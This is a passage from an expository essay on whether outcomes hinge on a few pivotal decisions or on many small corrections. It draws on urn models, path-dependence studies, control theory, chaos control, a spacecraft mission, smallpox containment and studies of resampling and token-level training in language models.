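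Suppose a lead of 10 sales is enough for a takeover. Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, and A's chance of taking over is $(10 + \text{lead})/20$. At a tie the chance is 50%, and the next sale moves it to 55% or 45%. At a lead of 9 the chance is 95%, and the next sale moves it to 100% or 90%. Every sale up to and including the one that completes the takeover therefore changes the chance by five percentage points, and later sales don't change it. On average, the takeover comes after 100 sales. People will probably remember the buyer who completed the lead of 10, but that sale mattered no more than any earlier one. An outcome can therefore be strongly path dependent even when influence over it is spread across many decisions.

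### The Pólya urn

Early choices matter more than later ones if each new choice is added to a growing stock. A simple example is the *Pólya urn*, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Red's share eventually approaches a fixed value, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first $n$ draws account for a fraction $n/(n+2)$ of the variance in that final share.

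1. If $k$ of the first $n$ draws are red, the urn contains $k+1$ red balls out of $n+2$, so red's share is $(k+1)/(n+2)$.
2. This share is also the expected final share. Red's chance of gaining the next ball equals its current share, so the share is expected to stay the same from one draw to the next.
3. Every value of $k$ from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. A particular sequence with $k$ red draws has probability $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, and there are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences. Multiplying the two gives $1/(n+1)$ for every $k$.
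4. A number that is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to $n$ has variance $n(n+2)/12$. To get the variance of the expected final share, we divide by $(n+2)^2$:

$$\frac{n(n+2)}{12\,(n+2)^2} = \frac{1}{12}\cdot\frac{n}{n+2}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches 1/12, the variance of the final share itself. The first $n$ draws therefore settle $n/(n+2)$ of the total.

| Number of draws | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
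|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance settled | 33% | 50% | 71% | 83% | 98% |

The tenth draw alone settles only 1.5%. In this process, a few early events account for most of the result, and anyone can tell in advance which events they are. The direction of their effect is also predictable. Adding a red ball always helps red, so someone who wants red to do well can act early without forecasting later draws. Still, even the first draw is far from decisive. If it is red, blue has a 25% chance of ending up with the majority.

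The result also depends on how many balls the urn holds at the start. With 100 of each colour, the first ten draws account for less than 5% of the variance in red's final share. That variance is also much smaller, so the share will usually be within a few percentage points of a half. An early decision can therefore have as little effect as a late one if much has already accumulated. The rule for adding balls matters too. If each draw added a ball of the other colour, red's share would tend towards a half whatever the first draws were.

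### The Music Lab

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006) tested whether real people's choices build on each other in a similar way. They set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with zero downloads, so each was a separate run from the same starting point.

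Popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so when participants could see the download counts. Success also became harder to predict, because the same song's popularity varied between worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th among participants who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality limited this variation, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

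The eight worlds show that path dependence occurs, but they don't show how much a single early download mattered. A later experiment came closer to testing a single intervention. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the accumulated download counts, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa, and then left the market alone. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. But the very best songs recovered over time, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall. So a one-off intervention in a path-dependent process can have lasting effects, but this intervention was massive, and people's own judgement of the songs gradually undid part of its effect.

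### QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of path dependence outside the laboratory. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Paul David (1985) argued that the layout helped to stop early typewriters' typebars from jamming, and that it survived after this problem had gone because typists had learned it and employers bought machines to suit them. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the speed gained from Dvorak's layout paid for retraining within ten days of full-time work. If so, a layout from the 1870s was still slowing typists down a century later.

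Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, criticized the evidence that Dvorak's layout was better than QWERTY. They pointed out that Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies during the war and may well have run its experiments on the layout. In a 1956 test for the US government, ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY. After that, they improved more slowly than a group given extra training on QWERTY.

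Both sides agree that QWERTY has lasted, but they disagree about how much worse it is than the alternative. The criticisms leave little reason to think it is much worse. If it isn't, the choice of layout had an extremely lasting effect without being pivotal, because typing would have gone about as well under the alternative. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that markets are to blame for a bad standard only if people could have known about a feasible better option and failed to adopt it. They doubted that anyone had documented such a case.

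Railway gauges are a better example of a costly early choice. In the late 1820s, George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway with the 4-foot-8½-inch gauge used on coal tramways, and more than half of the world's railways now use it. Engineers generally think wider tracks perform better, although they cost more to build. Spain, Russia and India adopted wider gauges and kept them, so Stephenson's gauge was not inevitable.

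### Effects that last for centuries

Economists have also looked for lasting effects of much older events. Melissa Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studied a system of forced labour that the Spanish authorities introduced in 1573 and abolished in 1812. Communities inside a certain boundary had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts close to the boundary on either side and estimated that households inside it now consume around 25% less than those outside. Nathan Nunn (2008), in *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, found that the African countries from which traders took the most slaves are now among the poorest.

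Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argued that many of the findings in this literature may be coincidences. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so data from a thousand districts contain much less information than a thousand independent observations. Two unrelated features that both vary smoothly across a map will often correlate by chance, and ordinary statistical tests can then produce an extremely significant result. Kelly re-examined 27 studies from leading journals and replaced the historical variable in each with random noise that varied smoothly in the same way. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did.

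In a later paper, *Understanding Persistence* (2020), he added simple controls for geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. Studies whose designs seemed more convincing did no better than the rest. A high level of statistical significance in such a study is therefore weak evidence by itself. The effects may still exist, because controls for geography can also remove a genuine historical effect that follows the same pattern on the map.

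Even the sound studies would be weak evidence of how often decisions have lasting effects, because researchers choose events that they already suspect had them. It is also unclear whether these effects come from a single decision. The viceroy Francisco de Toledo set up the mita, but later officials enforced it for 239 years. How much of the effect is due to the original order depends on what those officials would have done without it, as with the change of strategy against smallpox.

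## How many small conditional interventions steer an outcome

Making an effect last can take repeated action, as it did with the mita. People who want to keep something close to an aim for a long time usually rely on *feedback*. They observe the situation, compare it with the aim, correct any difference, and observe again. A driver keeps a car in its lane this way. Each turn of the wheel is a conditional intervention, and none has to be very accurate, because the driver soon sees any remaining error and can correct it.

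### A deviation that doubles

Suppose a system's deviation from its target doubles at every step, and an operator can correct it to within 0.01. After a single correction, a remaining error of 0.01 grows to about 10 in ten steps. If the operator corrects the system at every step, each error doubles only once before the next correction, so the deviation never exceeds 0.02.

| When the operator corrects | Largest deviation in ten steps | Accuracy needed to stay within 0.02 |
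|---|---|---|
| Every step | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Every second step | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| Every fifth step | 0.32 | 0.0006 |
| Only at the start | 10.24 | 0.00002 |

An operator who could act only at the start would have to be about 500 times as accurate to do equally well.

This success depends very little on any single correction. If the operator misses one, the deviation reaches 0.04, and the next correction brings it back to within 0.01. Each later correction therefore gets almost no counterfactual credit, like each vote in a unanimous committee, even though missing all of them would leave a deviation of 10.

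If only the final deviation mattered and corrections could be any size, one correction just before the end would be enough, but corrections are usually limited in size. Suppose the largest possible correction is 1 unit. Starting from an error of 0.01, the operator can miss six corrections in a row and still recover, because the deviation has only reached 1.28. After a seventh miss, it is 2.56. The largest correction then reduces it to 1.56, but it doubles to 3.12 and keeps growing whatever the operator does. The seventh choice is pivotal, but only because the operator missed the previous six corrections.

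### How much information control requires

Correcting a deviation requires information about it. The *data-rate theorem* gives the minimum number of bits needed to stabilize an unstable system, where one bit is enough to choose between two possibilities.

Suppose the operator of the doubling system knows only that the deviation lies somewhere in a range of width $L$. A message that picks out one of $M$ equal parts of the range narrows it to $L/M$. The operator cancels the part of the deviation that is now known, but the remaining uncertainty doubles by the next step, and new disturbances add a width $W$:

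$$L_{\text{next}} = \frac{2L}{M} + W$$

With two possible messages, or one bit per step, the range widens by $W$ at every step. With three possible messages it settles at $3W$, and with four at $2W$. The operator therefore needs more than one bit per step. This threshold is $\log_2 2$ because the deviation grows by a factor of 2 at each step.

Most systems have several quantities that can go wrong together. If the system is linear, there are usually particular directions in which a deviation is simply multiplied by a fixed factor at each step. These factors are the system's *eigenvalues*, written $\lambda_i$, and a direction is unstable if its eigenvalue is larger than 1 in size. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with extending the theorem to this case. The controller needs a rate $R$, in bits per step, of

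$$R \;>\; \sum_{|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

A system with eigenvalues of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 needs more than 1 + 0.585 = 1.585 bits per step. The eigenvalue of 0.5 adds nothing because deviations in that direction shrink by themselves. Nair and Evans showed that the same condition applies when disturbances can be arbitrarily large, provided the aim is to keep the average squared deviation bounded.

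An early decision can use only the information available at the time. It cannot account for disturbances that have not happened yet, and in an unstable system even a tiny disturbance soon has a large effect. Without disturbances, the operator could in principle gather all the information beforehand, but covering 100 steps of the doubling system would take about 100 extra bits, or thirty more decimal places, in the first measurement. One decision can adopt a rule for responding to later information, as Foege's change of strategy did, but the rule is useless unless that information arrives.

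The theorem does not require the interventions to be small or frequent. A detailed report and one big correction every ten steps can supply as many bits as small corrections at every step, although the deviation will be larger in between. If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, the required rate is zero, and the effect of a decision that gets the system into such a state will last without further intervention. Whether one early decision is enough therefore depends largely on whether the state it aims for maintains itself.

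These results are exact only for linear systems with known parameters. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that when the parameters are uncertain, the required rate also depends on the amount of uncertainty. For nonlinear systems, the same sum gives the rate needed to stay at an equilibrium point. But *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that for these systems, staying at a point, staying within a region and recovering from any starting state are fundamentally different problems. Nobody can calculate a bit rate for a government or an epidemic, but the reason for needing later information applies there too.

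### Controlling chaos

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) described a method very close to what John von Neumann had imagined, which was to stabilise any unstable motion with small pushes in the right places. In 1985 the physicist Freeman Dyson had argued that chaotic motion was uncontrollable, because a small disturbance leads only to some other chaotic motion. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* quotes his view that von Neumann had been wrong.

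Their method relies on chaotic systems typically containing infinitely many periodic orbits. A system exactly on one of these orbits would repeat the same motion forever, but the slightest deviation carries it away. The controller first finds some of the orbits from measurements, without knowing the system's equations, and chooses the one that performs best. It waits until the system comes close to that orbit, then changes one of the system's parameters slightly, just enough to put the next state on a path towards the orbit. Each time the system comes round, the controller measures again and chooses a new adjustment.

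The logistic map $4x(1-x)$ from the previous section maps 0.75 to itself, so 0.75 is a periodic orbit with a period of one step. The slope there is −2, so a small deviation $d$ doubles and changes sign at each step. Suppose an operator can change the 4 to $4 + p$, where $p$ is between −0.1 and 0.1. Since $x(1-x)$ is 0.1875 at 0.75, the next deviation is about $-2d + 0.1875p$, and the operator can make it almost zero by choosing $p = 10.7d$.

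With $p$ limited to 0.1, this works only if the deviation is less than about 0.0094. From a random start, the map takes about 145 steps on average to come that close. If it arrives with a deviation of 0.009, an adjustment of 0.096 reduces the deviation to less than 0.001 in one step. The next adjustment is less than 0.01, and later ones shrink to almost nothing. Without the adjustments, the map would wander over the whole interval again within about six steps.

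Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map, a chaotic rule for two quantities. As they reduced the maximum adjustment, the average wait grew according to a power law, which agreed well with their theory. When they added random noise, the system stayed near the chosen orbit for most of 1,500 steps but occasionally burst away from it, more often when the noise was stronger. After each burst, control could resume only when the system returned near the orbit.

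They also argued that chaos can be an advantage. A small change to the parameters of a stable system alters its behaviour only slightly, but a controller can use small changes to switch a chaotic system from one orbit to a very different one. The controller can choose only among orbits that the system already has.

The long wait is the method's main weakness. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) shortened it by *targeting*, which uses the system's sensitivity to small changes to bring it quickly to a desired state. Suppose the operator of the logistic map can shift $x$ by up to 0.001 in either direction. The possible values then span 0.002. This span doubles on average at each step, so after nine steps it covers roughly the whole interval from 0 to 1. One of the allowed shifts will therefore bring the map close to 0.75 in about nine steps instead of 145.

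However, the operator has to know $x$ and choose the shift to within about 0.00002. If the measurements are less accurate, the operator can aim roughly at first and push again as the system approaches the target. Shinbrot and colleagues found that their procedure worked even with noise. So a few well-timed pushes can steer a chaotic system to a target, but only if the operator has a good model of the system, and keeping it there takes repeated correction.

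### A spacecraft sent to a comet

NASA combined the two approaches with its ISEE-3 spacecraft. The spacecraft was already in space studying the solar wind when NASA scientist Robert Farquhar proposed sending it to Comet Giacobini-Zinner. Since the early 1970s, his team had been working on a fuel-saving route that used repeated flybys of the Moon, according to Drew Ex Machina's *ICE* (2015). NASA agreed to the plan in August 1982. The spacecraft passed the Moon five times, the last time at a distance of about 120 km on 22 December 1983, and the Moon's gravity put it on a path to the comet. On 11 September 1985 it passed within 7,862 km of the nucleus, becoming the first spacecraft to fly past a comet.

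The Moon could redirect the spacecraft so strongly only because small differences in the approach to a flyby become large differences afterwards, which saved fuel but also magnified mistakes. *Trajectory determination support and analysis for ISEE-3* (1984) describes how engineers collected data from three tracking stations, compared them with predictions and timed engine burns for the spacecraft's closest approaches to Earth, where they used the least fuel. With a typical 21 days of tracking, the engineers could determine the spacecraft's position to within 0.1 to 10 km and its speed to within 0.3 to 2 centimetres per second. Even if nothing magnifies it, an error of 2 centimetres per second adds up to 36 km in 21 days, which is large for a flyby at 120 km.

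HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner* counts 37 engine manoeuvres over eighteen months. Another count, covering the journey from the original orbit to the last flyby, gives fifteen, of which only four were planned. On either count, the mission needed many corrections as well as five moments at which a small change had a large effect. NASA's decision to go was also pivotal, since the spacecraft would not have gone near the comet without it. The engineers knew when the five moments would come because they could calculate the motion of the Moon and the spacecraft far in advance. Few people who try to influence human affairs can predict so far ahead when a small change will have a large effect.

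### Smallpox containment

The smallpox campaign had no equations, but its teams could observe and respond. A person with smallpox infected between 3.5 and 7 others on average in a population without immunity, according to *Estimating the medical capacity required to administer mass prophylaxis*. Cases therefore multiplied by that factor in each round of infection, much like the deviation in the doubling example. To make an outbreak shrink, the teams had to prevent at least 71% to 86% of these infections.

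The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80% of each country's population. It worked in some countries but failed in others where the disease was common. In Central Java, a 1969 survey found that vaccinators had reached more than 95% of the 23 million inhabitants. Even so, *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports over 1,700 cases there that year, nearly all among people the vaccinators had missed. Those people tended to live near each other, so the disease could still spread among them.

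A mass campaign in Central Java would have had to find up to 1.15 million more people. In Guinea, each team vaccinated an average of 2,000 people a day, according to *Smallpox Eradication*. At that rate, one team could have vaccinated the missing people in at most 575 days. That was easily manageable, but nobody knew where they were. Surveillance helped because each new case led workers to a place where the disease was spreading and people were still unprotected.

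People usually fell ill 10 to 14 days after infection, so a team that found a patient quickly also had some time to trace the contacts before they could start further outbreaks. A missed contact who fell ill became a new case for the next search. Some responses were large, however, with the number of vaccinations per case ranging from one to 70,000.

Smallpox was gone by 1980, but it is hard to say how much the change to containment contributed, because mass vaccination continued to protect many people and the vaccines and needles also improved. The idea of containment also predated 1968. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* notes that the 1966 global strategy already included weekly case reports and plans to vaccinate patients' contacts and neighbours. Those plans evidently had little effect until people in the field made containment their main task.

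### Small improvements in factories

Manufacturing has a longer and better-documented record of small changes. Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, used thirty years of detailed cost data from several DuPont rayon plants and found that technical change explained a very high proportion of the productivity increase. Tremblay (1998), in *Informal Thinkering*, cites this study and earlier work by Enos as evidence that many minor changes can together produce larger gains than changes that need heavy capital investment.

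Compounding makes this plausible. Sixty-nine successive cost reductions of 1% halve the cost of production, just as a single new process might. But a "minor" change here means a cheap one, and a cheap change can have a large effect. If a few clever adjustments produced most of the savings, the gains would still be concentrated, even though none of those adjustments required an expensive machine.

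Tremblay studied nine pulp and paper mills in Canada and India, spending five to ten days at each to interview staff and collect five to seven years of production and financial records. Occasional large technical changes did little to explain why some mills performed better than others. The differences depended much more on continuing sequences of smaller investments and on a steady stream of improvements that the mills never recorded as capital spending.

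Nine mills are a small sample, and differences between mills don't show how much of one mill's growth came from each kind of investment. If every mill had bought an equally good new machine, the purchases could have raised productivity everywhere without explaining any of the differences. Tremblay also found that the smaller investments often followed from the larger ones. If a machine only becomes profitable after fifty adjustments, the profit depends on both the purchase and the adjustments, just as opening the vault depended on both keys.

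### Where repeated correction fails

Correction is no help after an irreversible mistake. If the captain of B-59 had fired his torpedo, nobody could have undone it. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one is about 40%, however skilfully people respond to everything else. The only way to reduce that chance is to make the steps themselves safer.

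Delay can turn a correction into a new disturbance. In the doubling example, suppose the operator always subtracts the deviation measured one step earlier. Starting from 1, the deviation then goes 2, 2, 0, −4, −8, −8, 0, 16. The swings get wider because the operator keeps subtracting a deviation that has already changed. An operator who allows for the corrections already made can avoid this, but needs a good forecast. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, used this approach on chaotic systems that move too fast for the method of Ott and colleagues. They calculated each push one or more cycles ahead, which left time to measure the system and apply the push. Their simulations of the Hénon map showed that this could work.

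Feedback also steers the quantity people measure, which may differ from the one they care about. In the smallpox campaign, vaccinators told to reach more people vaccinated schoolchildren over and over because the children were easy to find. Vaccination totals rose while a large group remained unprotected. More of the same work would have raised the totals further without reaching that group.

A similar problem arises when all the errors point the same way. Suppose a navigator makes 100 moves, each with an error of 1 metre, and never checks the ship's position against a landmark. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, they typically add up to about 10 metres, but if they all go the same way, they add up to 100. Checking a landmark would reveal either error, but a second instrument with the same fault as the first would not. A hundred small decisions by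 people who share a mistaken belief can therefore go further wrong than a hundred equally bad decisions by people whose mistakes differ.

Finally, small steps can get stuck at a *local optimum*, where every small change makes things worse even though a much better state exists further away. Suppose a factory makes a product for $100 a tonne. Introducing either a new machine or a new product design alone would raise the cost to $110, but introducing both would reduce it to $80. A manager who tries one change at a time and keeps only the improvements will reject both.

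Utterback, in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, describes something like this in mature industries. Their production processes become so well integrated that even a minor change is extremely costly, because it may require changes to other parts of the process and to the product. He argues that a firm that resists change while technology and the market move on faces either economic decay or a revolutionary change. To reach $80 in the example, the manager has to decide to change the machine and the design together, even though neither change would have been worth trying alone.

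## What is found when decisions can be replayed

Researchers can easily rerun a *language model* with one decision changed, which nobody can do with history. A language model is a program that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, then draws one at random using those probabilities. Anyone who has the text up to some point can restart the model from exactly the same situation as often as they like.

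Researchers call this method *resampling*. It takes four steps:

1. Let the model write a complete answer.
2. Return to one decision point and keep everything before it.
3. Let the model finish the answer many times after its original choice, and many times after a different one.
4. Compare how often the two sets of answers reach a given outcome, then repeat the procedure at other decision points.

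If the model is right in 80 of 100 reruns after one choice and in 50 of 100 after the other, the first choice is better by about 30 percentage points. Chance typically shifts such a comparison by about 6 points, so this method easily detects pivotal decisions but misses small ones. If an answer contains a thousand decisions that each raise accuracy by 0.05 points, together they could raise it by 50 points, but detecting one of them would take about eight million reruns of each option. So a study that finds only a few large effects has not shown that the small ones add up to little.

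Resampling can show whether a process in which every choice depends on earlier ones tends to contain a few decisions with very large effects, and it can test ways of finding them. But it can't measure what percentage of outcomes in human affairs depends on such decisions. A model solving a maths problem has no opponent who adapts to its moves, and a program can check its answer, whereas Kennedy's advisers faced an opponent and historians still disagree about which of their choices were right.

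### Points in a tennis match

In a simple game, the chance of winning can be calculated instead of estimated from replays. If a tennis server wins 60% of points whatever the score, for example, their chance of winning the game can be calculated from any score. The importance of a point is that chance after the server wins the point, minus the chance after they lose it. Baseball's leverage index similarly measures how much a situation could change the chance of winning, compared with an average situation.

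| Score, server first | Chance of winning the game if the server wins the point | If the server loses it | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–0 | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
| 0–0 | 84% | 58% | 27 points |
| 30–30 or deuce | 88% | 42% | 46 points |
| 30–40 or advantage receiver | 69% | 0% | 69 points |

A point at 30–40 is 14 times as important as one at 40–0, but the points in the last row are 7% of all points played and account for only 15% of the total importance. Together with the row above, they are 20% of the points and account for 34% of the importance, far below the 80% in an 80/20 split.

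The differences are much larger over a whole match, because a point's effect on the set is its effect on the game times the game's effect on the set. If two equal players each win 60% of points on serve and have even chances in a tie-break at 6–6, a point at 30–40 when the deciding set stands at 5–5 is about 370 times as important as a point at 40–0 when the server leads 5–0. Players can tell from the score how important a point is, since the rules fix what each point is worth.

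### Forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that change a language model's final answer. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every position in a response, they tried up to ten alternative tokens that the model gave at least a 5% probability, and had the model complete the text 30 times after each one. This took about a million tokens per response. They then used a statistical test to look for positions where the mix of final answers changed abruptly.

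In one example, the model had to work out which actress a question referred to. For the first 33 tokens, its most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. Then it wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara", and nearly every rerun from that point ended in the wrong answer. Other forks were in places a reader wouldn't expect. In a word problem about electricity use, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket.

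The share of answers with at least one abrupt change varied by task. It was 63% when the model had to join the last letters of four names, 43% for multiple-choice exam questions, about 30% for maths word problems and for multi-step factual questions, 7% for stories, and zero for a simple puzzle about coin flips. In most answers without an abrupt change, the model was confident of one outcome throughout. In those cases, the question had largely settled the outcome before the model wrote anything, leaving little for large or small decisions to determine.

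Bigelow and colleagues also considered forks that the model could have taken but didn't. They estimated the chance of completing an answer without drawing any token that would change the mix of outcomes by as much as a move from 50–50 to about 92–8. The averages for the seven tasks ranged from 13% to 33%. The coin-flip puzzle averaged 20%, although none of its answers had shown an abrupt change. A low figure can arise without any especially risky step, since a 1% chance of drawing such a token at each of 160 steps would also give 20%. In most answers the risk did build up gradually, but in some a few tokens contributed much of it.

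### Which sentences matter

A single token is an odd unit for a decision, since it may be only part of a word. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences instead. They chose ten maths problems that a model with 14 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, with an average length of 144 sentences. For each sentence, they ran 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence in its place. From the second set, they kept only the continuations in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original.

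In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model at first headed toward an answer of 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 the model set out to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply.

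An older way of measuring importance, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the calculation at that point. That method ranks sentences that carry out calculations highest. Resampling ranks sentences that make plans or express doubts above them, because once the model has adopted a plan, it usually does the arithmetic anyway.

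Bogdan and colleagues do not report what share of the total effect came from the most important sentences. They also picked problems that the model often got right and often got wrong, where pivotal sentences should be easiest to find. Changing a sentence once may not remove its idea. *Thought Branches*, a follow-up also from 2025, found that models often bring a deleted idea back later, which it calls resilience. An idea that keeps returning can be essential even though no single appearance of it is, so the paper also measured what happens when the idea stays out of the whole solution.

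### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The best-known claim that a few choices matter most in language models is about how the models learn. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts problems with known solutions, and a training program makes the choices in its correct answers more likely. The program normally uses every token to adjust the model. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used only the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain.

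They measured uncertainty by *entropy*. If the possible next tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. In a sample of over a million tokens, about half had an entropy below 0.01, while the top fifth were above 0.67. The most uncertain tokens were often words that begin a new step, such as "however", "since" and "suppose", while the most certain ones typically finished a word or formula.

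Leaving out the other 80% did no harm and sometimes helped. The average score on six maths tests rose from 66.6% to 70.7% for a model with 32 billion parameters and from 61.4% to 64.4% for one with 14 billion, but barely changed for one with 8 billion (53.7% to 54.2%). Training the smallest model only on the more certain 80% gave much worse results.

On one of the tests, the largest model's answers averaged about 12,200 tokens, so even the selected fifth came to more than 2,400 decisions per answer. The experiment also shows which tokens are useful for learning, not which ones decide an answer.

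*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) later found the same pattern, with high entropy at connecting words and low entropy at routine steps. But in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), training only on a high-entropy group of tokens was unstable, while training on a random fifth gave the steadiest approximation to training on all tokens. If a random fifth can approximate the full set, success with a selected fifth is weak evidence that the selected tokens matter more, and the poor results from training on the other 80% are better evidence.

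High entropy can also mean that the model is choosing between ways of saying the same thing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", and proposes rerunning the answer to check each supposed fork. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) proves that ranking positions by total entropy and ranking them by entropy over content alone can select sets with no positions in common. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) tested which tokens a model could not reason without, and found that a token's importance was almost uncorrelated with its entropy, with a correlation below 0.07 on one maths test.

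*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that 5% of tokens accounted for 49.9% of the change that training made to a model's probabilities, and 10% for 70.3%. The sample was small, at 2,048 tokens from 32 maths problems. Because the figures measure changes in probabilities, a large shift from one synonym to another would count towards them without changing any answer.

### Borrowing a trained model's choices

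A more direct test is to let the untrained model, P, write an answer and replace only some of its tokens with the choices of the trained model, Q. This measures how much of the gain from P to Q a small share of Q's choices can provide.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) did this in both directions on a 32-billion-parameter model, intervening where the two versions' probabilities differed most. The problems came from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The table gives results for two training methods, one of which improved the model much more.

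| Training | Replacement | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Trained choices into untrained model | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
| Weaker | Untrained choices into trained model | 29 (5%) | 26% | about 8% |
| Stronger | Trained choices into untrained model | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| Stronger | Untrained choices into trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | about 8% |

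So a small minority of tokens could supply the whole gain or destroy it, but no handful within that minority stood out. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of replacements, and the stronger training method needed several times as many replacements. In the first row, the average replacement added a little under half a percentage point. Many of the replaced words looked interchangeable to a human reader.

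Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found one exception. Training had raised a smaller model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Replacing the untrained model's top-ranked token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and just forcing the untrained model to start with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, or 35% of the gain. The later replacements, roughly 250 per answer, added another 5.2 percentage points, so the first word raised accuracy about 150 times as much as an average later replacement.

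That figure is uncertain. Forcing the slightly longer opening "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the untrained model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. The opening may also work partly by making the later replacements more useful. If so, the share of the gain credited to each depends on which is counted first, as it did with the two keys of the vault.

The later choices were hard to turn into a simple rule. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, often before checking its work, while the untrained model wrote it 0.3 times. Zhang and colleagues forced the untrained model to write "Wait" whenever it began a new section right after a formula. Accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%, apparently because the rule often inserted the word at the wrong time, interrupting reasoning that was going well.

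Although the procedure changed only 4% of the tokens, it ran both models at every position to find where they disagreed. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) used disagreement in the same way, and replacing 8% of a very small model's tokens brought its performance close to that of a model about 13 times its size. Entropy can be measured with the untrained model alone, but *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that it was worse than measures of the difference between the models for choosing which tokens to replace. In these experiments the important choices were rare, but finding them took continuous monitoring by a stronger model.

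### Spending a fixed budget of help

*Teaching on a Budget* (Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor, 2013) found that the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when a teacher gave it. The teacher was a trained program that could advise a learning program only a limited number of times as the learner played the video game Pac-Man or tried to drive an underpowered car up a hill. One strategy saved the advice for situations where the teacher's estimates of the value of the best and worst actions were far apart. Another also waited until the learner was about to make a mistake, since advice achieves nothing if the learner would have chosen well anyway.

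Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, tested a similar idea on language models doing simulated household tasks, such as finding an object that someone may have moved. A weak model acted by default and could ask a stronger one to choose its next move. The researchers trained a third model to predict the chance of success from any situation, and treated a low predicted chance as a sign of difficulty.

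With similar amounts of help, asking only in difficult situations worked better than handing over the rest of a difficult task. But choosing those situations by the difficulty score alone worked badly. Suppose the rule calls for help whenever the predicted chance of success is below 50%:

1. The chance falls to 45%, so the stronger model makes one move.
2. The move raises the chance to 55%, and the rule returns control to the weak model.
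3. The weak model doesn't know how to continue from there, and its next move brings the chance back to 45%.
4. The rule calls for help again, and the cycle repeats until time runs out.

In Min and colleagues' published example, the score-based rule got trapped this way, while help at random moments led to success by step 10. With a random schedule, the weak model may get help twice in a row and move past the obstacle, or get help while things are going well and finish.

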